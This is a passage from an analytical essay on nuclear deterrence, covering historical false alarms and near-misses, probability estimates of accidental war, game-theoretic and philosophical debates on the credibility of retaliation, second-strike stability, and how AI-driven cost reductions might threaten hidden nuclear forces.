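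The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan looks at organisations more than individuals. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents* to nuclear weapons. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads so quickly that people have little time to stop it. Nuclear command has both features, and adding safeguards can make it more complex. The 1979 alarm, for example, began with a test of the warning computers.

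Sagan argues that the alarm could have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation. He also thinks officials learn too little from such events, because they blame a faulty chip or a careless technician and leave the design unchanged.

In his memo to Carter, Brown defended the safeguards, arguing that independent sensors had exposed the error, people had overruled the computers, and the system had corrected its mistakes before they could spread. He also assured Carter that the same accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

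Three more false alerts followed within seven months, from other causes. In June 1980 a NORAD computer began replacing some of the zeros in its routine messages with 2s, so the count of missiles launched changed from "000" to 2 and then 200. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but this time no fighters took off. Brown then told Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert, though he still trusted the people reading the data to prevent anything irreversible.

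The episode supports Sagan in that errors returned in forms the repairs did not cover, and Brown in that people caught every one. But those people had several working sensors to compare, and no crisis was under way. Savitsky, by contrast, had no second sensor and no contact with Moscow.

### Thirteen escapes

If each of the thirteen incidents that Lewis and colleagues reviewed had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the probability of avoiding war in all thirteen was 0.9^13, or about 25%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 0.99^13, or about 88%.

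Thirteen escapes therefore favour a 1% chance per incident over a 10% chance by about 3.5 to one. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put 78% on the lower figure, and someone who first thought 10% three times as likely as 1% should now be almost evenly divided. This is a real shift, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement. It would take 32 escapes to favour 1% over 10% by twenty to one. By the usual 95% standard, thirteen escapes rule out only chances above about 21% per incident. They also do almost nothing to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since at 0.1% the probability of surviving all thirteen was 99%.

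That last distinction is the one that matters for very long periods. The thirteen incidents took place over forty years, and at that rate there would be about 325 in a thousand years. If the risk is 1% each time, the chance of surviving them all is about 4%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 72%. Even the lower of the two original figures is far too high for a threat meant to last a millennium.

This evidence also can't be added to the 81 years without nuclear war, because surviving the incidents and having no nuclear war are the same fact. If each of the thirteen incidents had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk over 81 years would be 0.16% a year. At 10% each, it would be 1.6% a year. The absence of nuclear war over that period isn't enough to distinguish between rates like these either.

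The assumption that all the incidents were equally dangerous is false. Three of them happened in October 1962, and some came much closer to nuclear war than others. If the B-59 incident had a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war and the other twelve had none, the chance of getting through all thirteen without one was 50%. Tertrais would then be right about twelve of the thirteen cases, but Lewis and colleagues would still be right that the world was lucky.

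### Whether accidents have become rarer

Accidents with American nuclear weapons seem to have become less common as the United States kept fewer bombers on alert and modernised its weapons. Bennett warns that the decline may not be real, because recent accidents may still be secret while older ones have become public. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning systems had continued to fail after 1980 but that these failures had not led to alerts.

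Lewis and colleagues doubt that the handling of nuclear weapons has improved as much as people assume. In August 2007 an American crew flew a bomber between two bases, apparently without knowing that it carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided. Neither event brought anyone close to using a weapon, so neither is a near-miss in the sense used here, but both are evidence that the organisations responsible for these weapons can be careless.

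Secrecy makes any trend hard to establish, especially outside the United States. Most of the known incidents are American, which Bennett says is partly because the US government has declassified more than any other. The Soviet cases are known mainly from American intelligence and memoirs published after the Soviet Union collapsed. The submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 story quiet for almost forty years. Much less is known about Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

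If unknown incidents brought the total from 13 to 130, surviving them all would suggest that each was less dangerous, with an upper bound of about 2.3% on the risk per incident by the rule of three. The estimated yearly risk would stay roughly the same, because the larger number of incidents would offset the lower risk of each. Secret near-misses matter more for what they could teach about how safeguards fail than for their effect on this estimate.

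Bennett expects future close calls to come mostly from newer nuclear powers with small, scattered arsenals and limited warning systems. Some of them also have less time to decide because their rivals' missiles travel a shorter distance. If he is right, a decline in American accidents is weak evidence of a worldwide decline.

### Carrying out a threat by mistake

Nobody in the five cases wanted a nuclear war. Savitsky called for the torpedo because he thought a war had already started. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and asked for confirmation that the bombers were taking off. Both men were preparing to retaliate, as deterrence requires of people who believe they are under attack.

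A deterrent threat depends on someone deciding whether the other side has done the forbidden thing. If that person wrongly decides that it has, the threat is carried out against a side that complied. This can happen even when both sides want peace and intend to retaliate only if attacked, because the mistake is about whether an attack has happened.

Such a mistake is more likely in a crisis. Suppose that on an ordinary night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and a real attack would always set off the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that night might rise to 1 in 100. The same equipment's alarms would then be right about 91% of the time, so even an officer who reasoned perfectly would believe a false alarm.

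Crises also weaken the safeguards. Bennett notes that forces on higher alert remove some of their protections and have less time to decide, while their commanders more readily believe the worst. Decision time can be very short even in peacetime. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. He wrote that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

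Waiting for confirmation would prevent most of these mistakes, but a government that waits may lose its weapons or its leaders to a real attack. In the late 1970s American planners added an option to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air, which Blair thought weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack first. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders if nuclear weapons were exploding and they had lost contact with the leadership. Perimeter made retaliation more certain, but it also left fewer people who could question whether an attack was real.

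Some strategists have considered the danger that events will slip out of control useful, because it can make a threat more believable. But that danger also means that, even if no leader would ever choose nuclear war, the yearly chance of the threats being carried out is at least as high as the chance that someone believes a false alarm and acts on it. The threats could remain in place forever without being carried out only if the chance of such a mistake also kept falling fast enough.

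## Why a threat that would be pointless to carry out can still deter

Savitsky and Brzezinski were ready to retaliate because they thought an attack had begun. A leader with more time to think might see less reason to retaliate. If the attack is real, deterrence has already failed, and retaliation won't save anyone the attack has killed. An enemy who expects the leader to reason this way has no reason to fear the threat. Strategists call this the *credibility problem* and have proposed several solutions, some of which make the threat much more likely to be carried out than others.

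### The game solved backwards

Suppose a state is thinking of seizing a small territory that a nuclear-armed rival has promised to defend. The territory is worth 1 to each of them. If the defender retaliates with nuclear weapons, the attacker replies in kind, and each side loses another 100.

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 1 | −1 |
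| Attack, then retaliation | −99 | −101 |

The attacker moves first, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. After an attack, the defender gets −1 by accepting the loss and −101 by retaliating, so a defender who cares only about these payoffs accepts the loss. The attacker can work this out in advance, so it expects to get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. It therefore attacks, just as it would have without the threat.

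After an all-out attack, the defender may have little left to lose by retaliating. But retaliation would still save no one, and it would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack.

The game also has a peaceful solution of a weaker kind. If the attacker expects retaliation, it holds back, and the defender loses nothing by planning to retaliate because it never has to carry out the plan. Neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. In such a rivalry, a threat could stand for decades without being carried out. Solving the game backwards rules this outcome out, because the defender would drop the plan if an attack came.

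Many theorists have instead modeled nuclear rivalry as Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down and a collision is the worst result for both. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out that a collision can never be an equilibrium in this game. These theorists therefore see accidental war as the main danger. But they assumed that conclusion when they chose the game, so it is not evidence that leaders would never choose war.

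### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known answer is in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later illustrated it with two mountaineers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse, an example that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would die, but either can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip.

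Governments can do something similar by raising alert levels or sending warships into each other's path. The defender in the game only has to do something that might lead to a nuclear war, not choose to fight one. The American hunt for Soviet submarines near Cuba created that kind of risk, whether or not anyone in Washington wanted it to.

Let *S* be what the target would gain by going ahead, *L* what it would lose in a war, and *p* the chance that going ahead leads to war. Going ahead is worth *S* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth 0, so the target holds back if *p* is greater than *S*/*L*. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, any risk of war above 1% is enough to deter the target.

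The defender runs the same risk by making the threat. If it would also lose 100 in a war, a 1% risk means an average loss of 1, which is what the territory is worth to it. At 1.5%, both sides would prefer to back down. If the defender valued the territory at 2, however, it would accept a risk of up to 2%, and the attacker would give way first. Threats of this kind therefore favour the side that cares more about the outcome or, if both care equally, the side that is willing to hold out longer.

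A threat that works by creating a real risk of war can't be repeated forever without someone eventually carrying it out. If each crisis carries a 1% risk of war, the chance of getting through 69 crises without war is 0.99^69, or about 50%. After 230 crises, it is about 10%.

More destructive weapons make war rarer but do not reduce the average loss per crisis. If the target would lose 10,000 in a war instead of 100, a risk of just over 0.01% is enough to deter it, and it takes about 6,900 crises for the chance of war to reach 50%. But *pL* still has to exceed *S* in every crisis, so the hundredfold increase in loss offsets the hundredfold drop in risk. More destructive weapons therefore do little to address Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about the total harm from executed threats.

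In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), the political scientist Joseph Nye objects to calculations that treat each crisis like a separate coin toss. He thinks human dealings are more like loaded dice, because the result of one throw changes the odds on the next. The danger was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before.

He is right that leaders can learn, and they may learn to avoid crises altogether. But if they make each crisis too safe, the threat stops working, because a target that knows the risk is below *S*/*L* has no reason to hold back. Nye calls this the *usability paradox*: a nuclear threat deters only if the weapons might be used, but making their use more likely also makes disaster more likely. Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, objects to Schelling's threat precisely because "it leaves something to chance".

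The target, though, responds to the risk it perceives, which may differ from the real one. If it thinks a crisis carries a 1% risk of war when the true figure is 0.01%, it will still back down, and the chance of war over 69 crises will be only 0.7%. A chance threat could last much longer if targets consistently overestimated the danger.

### Giving up the choice

A *commitment device* is anything that binds a party in advance to an act it might later prefer to avoid. In the game above, a device that made retaliation automatic would remove the defender's option of accepting the loss. The attacker would then get −99 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it would hold back.

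In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes how a government can hand the decision to retaliate to people known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. The strategist Herman Kahn had imagined an extreme example of such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His *doomsday machine* was a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected a forbidden attack. Kahn thought it might deter very well, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone and give nobody a chance to intervene.

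Such a device also has to be public, because it can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. A secret device is as dangerous as a public one. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but delays announcing it for a few days, and an American bomber sets it off in the meantime.

The real Soviet system, Perimeter, had the same defect. It entered service in 1985, but Moscow did not announce it, and most Americans who heard of it did so only after Bruce Blair described it in 1993. By most accounts it was not fully automatic, because the leadership had to switch it on in a crisis and the launch orders still depended on the officers in its bunker.

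Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch missiles by mistake. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, thought it would calm leaders who had received an uncertain warning. They could wait, because they knew that someone would retaliate even if they died. On this account, the system mainly influenced the Soviet leaders themselves, and it could do so even if the United States didn't know it existed.

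Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. According to press reports, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

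The submarines and the letters are public knowledge, but the contents of the letters are secret. If every prime minister had ordered the commanders not to fire, Moscow would have had no way of knowing, and the deterrent effect would have been the same. With a doomsday machine, what the enemy fears cannot differ in this way from what would actually happen.

An automatic device also removes the chance to stop after an error. Suppose that a false alarm reaches the final decision once a century on average, and that the person responsible stops nine out of ten. The risk of carrying out the threat by mistake is then 0.1% a year. An automatic device would raise it to 1% a year, and the risk over a century would rise from about 10% to 63%.

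If a mistaken war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the device must lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.9 percentage points to be worth having. That would be a large reduction, since Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war from all causes at only about 1% a year, and most forecasters gave lower figures.

Sagan argues that deterrence can be stable even under an irrational leader, provided there are "organizational guardrails" to restrain him. He cites James Mattis, President Trump's defence secretary, who delayed carrying out some of the president's rashest military orders. Subordinates who can delay orders make it less likely that a threat will be carried out by mistake, but they also make retaliation less certain because they might delay a justified order.

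### Whether a rational leader could mean it

Without a machine, a leader could try simply to decide now to retaliate later. Kavka asked whether a rational and decent person could do this. He considers cases with four features:

- To prevent a terrible wrong, the defender must probably intend to harm innocent people in return, because the other side would see through a bluff.
- The intention would very likely work.
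- The threatened harm is about as great as the harm it would prevent, or smaller.
- If the threat failed, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out.

Kavka thinks it would be right to form the intention to retaliate in such a case, since it would probably save millions of people and harm nobody, but wrong to act on it. A rational and good person who knew this could not form the intention. Such a person might therefore have a duty to become worse, for example through training that made revenge seem more important than innocent lives. Someone already vengeful enough to retaliate might have a duty not to reform.

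He later invented a case that doesn't involve bombs, the *toxin puzzle*, which the philosopher David Gauthier retells in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions and will pay you before you are due to drink. By morning you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

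Gauthier would drink the toxin. He thinks it is rational to be the kind of person who follows through, because only such a person gets the million. He had defended nuclear retaliation in the same way in 1984. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out his argument. The intention to retaliate is rational because it prevents an attack, and an act is rational if it expresses an intention that was rational to adopt. On this argument, retaliation is also rational, even though it does no good once an attack has happened.

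One reply, which MacIntosh takes from the philosopher Mark Vorobej, is that the best intention changes after an attack. A firm plan to retaliate may keep the peace beforehand, but once an attack has happened, the best plan is to do no more harm. If rational people should act on the best intention available, they should then drop the plan to retaliate. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if the defender has a prior commitment that guarantees retaliation, which brings back the problem of the machine.

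In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis argues that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. He admits that forming the intention might cause the wrongful retaliation if deterrence fails.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit argues against Gauthier's principle with an example about threats. You and I are on a desert island, and you keep threatening to set off a bomb unless I serve you. I make myself into someone who ignores all threats, which is a sensible way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it would be rational for me to refuse and die. Parfit thinks it was rational for me to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would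 be irrational to ignore this one.

Gauthier gave up his defence of nuclear retaliation in 1994 because he had come to see a basic difference between threats and promises. If I promise to help with your harvest after you help with mine, I have to keep the promise only if you have helped me, and I still come out ahead. But I have to carry out a threat only if it has failed, and doing so leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. Drinking the toxin is like keeping the promise, since the drinker is ill for a day but has a million dollars.

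Gauthier still thought that a policy of making threats could be rational. A company might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices, even when a particular price war loses money, because the policy pays over time. If nine threats each gain it 1 and the tenth costs it 5, it comes out ahead. But no number of earlier successes could make up for carrying out an *apocalyptic threat*, his term for a threat that would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out. He concluded that a rational person could not knowingly and sincerely make such a threat, even if it would very probably succeed.

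These positions have different consequences for long-standing threats. If the early Gauthier was right, rational parties would carry out the threat if deterrence failed. If the later Gauthier was right, they would never deliberately carry out a threat that meant their own ruin. An equally rational enemy would know this, so the parties making the threat would have to rely on bluff, chance or machines.

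The later view is more convincing, but real governments might not act accordingly, because their leaders may not be rational in Gauthier's sense. Anger or loyalty to the dead could lead them to retaliate anyway.

### Existential deterrence

David Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, thought strategists worried too much about credibility. He describes two usual ways to address the problem. Supporters of mutually assured destruction raise *L* by threatening something so dreadful that even a small chance of it deters. Their opponents raise *p* by planning a *counterforce strike*, an attack on the enemy's weapons, which is easier to believe in because it would serve a purpose.

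Lewis compares a nuclear power to a man who keeps a tiger in his house. A sensible burglar stays away without working out what the tiger would do at each step, because nobody can be sure what a tiger will do. On this view, called *existential deterrence*, the weapons deter by existing, whatever their owner says or intends, so the owner doesn't need to vow useless revenge. If deterrence failed, he wanted the survivors to attack only the enemy's remaining weapons, and to spare civilians as far as possible.

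He also doubted that a real leader would ever face the choice in Kavka's paradox. After a large attack, the president would not know how much of the country was left, how many enemy missiles remained or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so even if retaliation were useless, nobody could know it. This weakens the argument from solving the game backward, which assumes that the defender knows the payoffs. It also means that a well-meaning leader might fire, which makes the threat easier to believe and more likely to be carried out.

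Some historical evidence supports existential deterrence. Nye reports that interviews with participants in the Cuban missile crisis showed that even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy, despite America's huge nuclear superiority. *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan* (Skeffington and Stirrup, 2026) explains that Quinlan, the leading British official on nuclear policy, also thought a modest chance of unacceptable force could be enough to deter. He wanted Britain to show that it was willing to use its weapons while leaving the exact conditions unclear.

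Quinlan listed the Falkland Islands in 1982 among the failures of deterrence. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded territory belonging to Britain, which did, presumably because it did not believe Britain would use them over the islands. The existence of nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack when the stake looks too small to justify using them.

Of the four answers, existential deterrence offers the best hope that a threat can stand for a very long time without being carried out. It requires no automatic response and no promise of revenge, so leaders can wait when a warning is doubtful. It could work even if the real chance of deliberate retaliation were tiny, as long as the enemy still feared it.

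That fear might not last. Suppose the enemy estimates the danger by Laplace's rule, counting each crisis as a trial. After *n* crises without war, it puts the risk in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). With a stake of 1 and a loss of 100, the estimate falls below the 1% needed to deter it after 99 crises. A cautious enemy might stay afraid for longer, but every crisis that ends peacefully gives it some reason to be less afraid. Advanced AI systems that could inspect each other's intentions might not need to wait for that evidence.

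## Second-strike capability and the incentive to attack first

A threat to retaliate means little if the enemy can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Vulnerable weapons also give both sides a reason to attack early, because the enemy could escape retaliation by striking first and the owner could lose the weapons by waiting. A situation has *first-strike stability* when neither side has this reason to attack, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) treats first-strike stability as the essence of strategic stability. War is still possible in a stable situation, but only if a government deliberately chooses it.

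### Ten bombers against ten thousand missiles

In the 1950s many commentators thought major war had become almost impossible once both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness.

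Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the United States kept the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving a huge attack at around one in a million. A peacetime count of weapons does not show how many would be left to strike back. Schelling made the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he wrote that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

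Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If a weapon had an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, its chance of clearing all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. A sensible enemy would also concentrate on the hurdle that was hardest for the defender.

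### When fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

Wohlstetter and Schelling both compared two vulnerable nuclear forces to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but only the one who shoots first is likely to live. Each therefore has a reason to shoot as soon as he suspects the other is about to, and the survivor can honestly plead self-defence.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides' fears of surprise attack could reinforce each other until they went to war, even though both preferred peace. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A side gets *h* if it catches the other by surprise and −*h* if it is caught.

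| Your choice | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | *h* | 0 |
| Hold back | 1 | −*h* |

The other side may also attack when it should not, through accident or irrationality, with a known probability *P*. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h* on average, and holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Attacking is better if *P* is greater than 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, it makes sense to attack only when the other side is more than 50% likely to do so. If it is worth 95% as much, any chance above 5% is enough.

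Secure retaliation changes two of the numbers in the table. A surprise attack is worth much less than peace, because the attacker will suffer retaliation. A side that is hit first is no worse off than if both had attacked together, because its weapons survive in either case, so the −*h* becomes 0. Holding back is then worth 1 − *P*, which is more than (1 − *P*)*h* for any *P* below 1. Even a government almost certain of an attack would gain nothing by going first. Real forces come close to this ideal only if a first strike would do little to reduce the damage from the enemy's retaliation.

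Schelling found that fear does not build up gradually between two sides that calculate in this way. If *P* is below 1 − *h* for both, neither attacks on purpose. If it is above that level for even one, both attack at once, because one has a reason to attack and the other knows it. Fear does build up when people act from nerves, as a householder and an armed burglar might, because each becomes more likely to shoot as he sees the other grow more nervous. This is probably closer to a real nuclear crisis, since the submarine captain and the officials described earlier had minutes to decide.

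A country can therefore benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe from attack. Schelling thought a state might even benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He wanted the US Navy to search hard for ways to detect Soviet submarines while hoping that no such ways existed. By the same reasoning, a weapon that can only kill civilians is less provocative than one accurate enough to destroy missiles, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. Schelling compared the result to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side could now hold the other's population hostage without moving anyone.

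### How many weapons survive

Suppose a country has 400 warheads, and each has a 5% chance of surviving a surprise attack, regardless of what happens to the others. On average, 20 survive. The chance that none survive is 0.95^400, or about 1 in 800 million, and the chance that at least ten survive is above 99%.

Now suppose the same 400 warheads are on five submarines, 80 on each, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each submarine. An average of 40 warheads survive, twice as many as before. But the attacker has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of sinking all five submarines.

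| Force of 400 warheads | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets, each with a 5% chance of surviving | 20 | 1 in 800 million |
| Five submarines, each with a 10% chance of surviving | 40 | 59% |
| Separate targets, plus a 10% chance that one method defeats them all | 18 | 10% |

The submarines would still deter most attacks, because the attacker would face a 41% chance of losing dozens of cities. In the earlier example of the disputed territory, a risk of just over 1% was enough. But in a severe crisis, a leader who thought war was coming anyway might prefer a 59% chance of escaping retaliation to the near-certainty of being hit first.

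Schelling used a similar calculation to argue that larger arsenals can be more stable. Suppose a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to push it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A treaty limit of 800 missiles per side would therefore be harder to exploit by cheating than a limit of 200. Schelling thought this calculation too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows that cutting weapons can make a first strike easier.

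His calculation, like the first two rows of the table, assumes that each weapon survives or is lost independently of the others. The last row drops that assumption. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker can defeat the whole force with one method, such as blocking the order to fire, the average number of surviving warheads hardly changes, but the chance that none survives, or none can be used, rises from 1 in 800 million to 10%. Doubling the force to 800 warheads would double the average but would not change the 10% chance.

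A country is more likely to be able to retaliate if its weapons would fail for different reasons. If it has missiles in silos, submarines and bombers, and each group has an independent 10% chance of failing completely, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if all three need an order from one command centre, and the attacker has a 5% chance of blocking that order, the risk of no retaliation rises to about 5%. Wohlstetter saw this problem with submarines and airborne bombers, which are hard to hit but also hard to contact if the enemy destroys the communication centres. Britain's letters of last resort and the Soviet Perimeter system were both attempts to get around it. Spreading weapons out, whether across an ocean or between galaxies, helps only if no single method can defeat them all.

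### Whether secure retaliation kept the peace

The strategist Bernard Brodie argued at the start of the nuclear age that countries with nuclear weapons would be unlikely to fight each other. Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and others later developed this into the *theory of the nuclear revolution*. They argued that under mutually assured destruction, neither side can win a war, however many more weapons it has. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He also argued, in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, that a small force deters as well as a large one, provided no enemy can be confident of destroying it.

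If that is right, nuclear rivals should have had little reason to race for more weapons, compete for allies or start crises. *The Revolution that Failed*, by Brendan Green, and *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, both published in 2020, point out that the superpowers did all three. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on these and two other books, summarizes the case Green, Lieber and Press make. Green uses declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American officials treated arms control as a form of competition, trying to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting their own advantage in quality.

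Green, Lieber and Press argue that the safety of nuclear forces rose and fell with technology, so mutual vulnerability was never permanent. Soviet submarines are an example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the US Navy was at times good at tracking them from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent, but an important part of it was less secure than the theory assumes.

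Lieber and Press add that a small, vulnerable arsenal can be dangerous to its owner. In peacetime, the risk that a few weapons would survive may be enough to prevent an attack, but once a war has begun, the enemy has an urgent reason to destroy the arsenal. They think the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely but would have made the damage to the Soviet Union far worse if war had come.

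These critics accept that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers less likely, but they dispute that leaders saw no use in a nuclear advantage once the enemy had a secure second strike. Many academics think that if even a tenth of an enemy's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that having more weapons than the enemy is pointless. American governments have long followed a different policy, *damage limitation*, because they think losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A government that thinks this way still sees some value in striking first if it expects a war.

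The history therefore only partly supports the idea that secure retaliation produced the peace. From 1945 to 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, and it chose not to. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not accept such an attack and to their wish not to look like the aggressor. For years afterwards the Soviet force was small and exposed, and the peace still held. Kennedy's caution over Cuba suggests that perhaps even a modest chance of retaliation was enough, which would make deterrence easier to reproduce elsewhere. But fewer than 61 of the quiet years since 1965 may count as a test of two fully secure forces facing each other, and part of the peace may be due to moral and political restraint, which other societies might not share.

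Secure retaliation may also make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that if two rivals each knew the other could not disarm them, they might feel freer to fight with conventional weapons, or even to use a few nuclear ones. Strategists call this the *stability-instability paradox*. Jervis replied that it exaggerates how safe leaders would feel, since a small war can escalate even when nobody wants it to. Pakistan and India fought in the Kargil district in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and Mark Bell argues in another of the reviewed books that Pakistan's nuclear posture had emboldened the country. The war stayed limited, which fits Jervis's view that leaders remain afraid of escalation, but that fear did not prevent the war.

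### What AI could do to hidden weapons

Advances in AI could make hidden weapons easier to find and those that survive a first strike easier to shoot down. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The attacker would have to destroy every silo, find every submarine and mobile launcher, prevent a launch on warning and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

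Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out an extra weapon on the other. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country that relies on missile defence loses the arms race. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If only one country had such AI, its costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same. If its interceptors cost $100,000 each, building them would make sense.

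His example requires a larger drop in cost than he forecasts. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Even at equal cost, though, a country much richer than its rival could win.

The tenfold cut is uncertain. At the two rocket launch companies Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that work free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the present total, so overall costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, because the price of many components comes mostly from design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although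 its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Attackers have had a cost advantage before. Wohlstetter estimated in 1958 that a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing about $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for misses, the attacker's cost advantage was at least ten to one. The United States could not have removed that advantage by building more bomber bases, but hardened silos and submarines made its weapons harder to destroy.

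Pimpale's most serious challenge to today's forces is that a single system could expose both submarines and mobile land launchers. He proposes a large network of radar satellites that could detect the faint wakes of submarines and follow the launchers. Having both is valuable partly because an enemy has needed different methods to find them. If each had an independent 10% chance of being exposed, the chance of both being exposed would be 1%. If one satellite network could expose both, that chance could be as high as 10%. Radar would detect submarines only in certain conditions, though, and he thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to keep track of them.

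A country that was falling behind could build more weapons, but under the reversed ratio each one would cost more to build than the attacker would spend to defeat it. The country could try to sabotage its rival's AI development before the gap grew too large. It could also seek a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research, though Pimpale doubts the leading country would have any reason to sign.

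### Why deterrence may survive, and at what price

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are very quiet. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single one could lose the war. The defender could also broadcast recordings of submarine noise, cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

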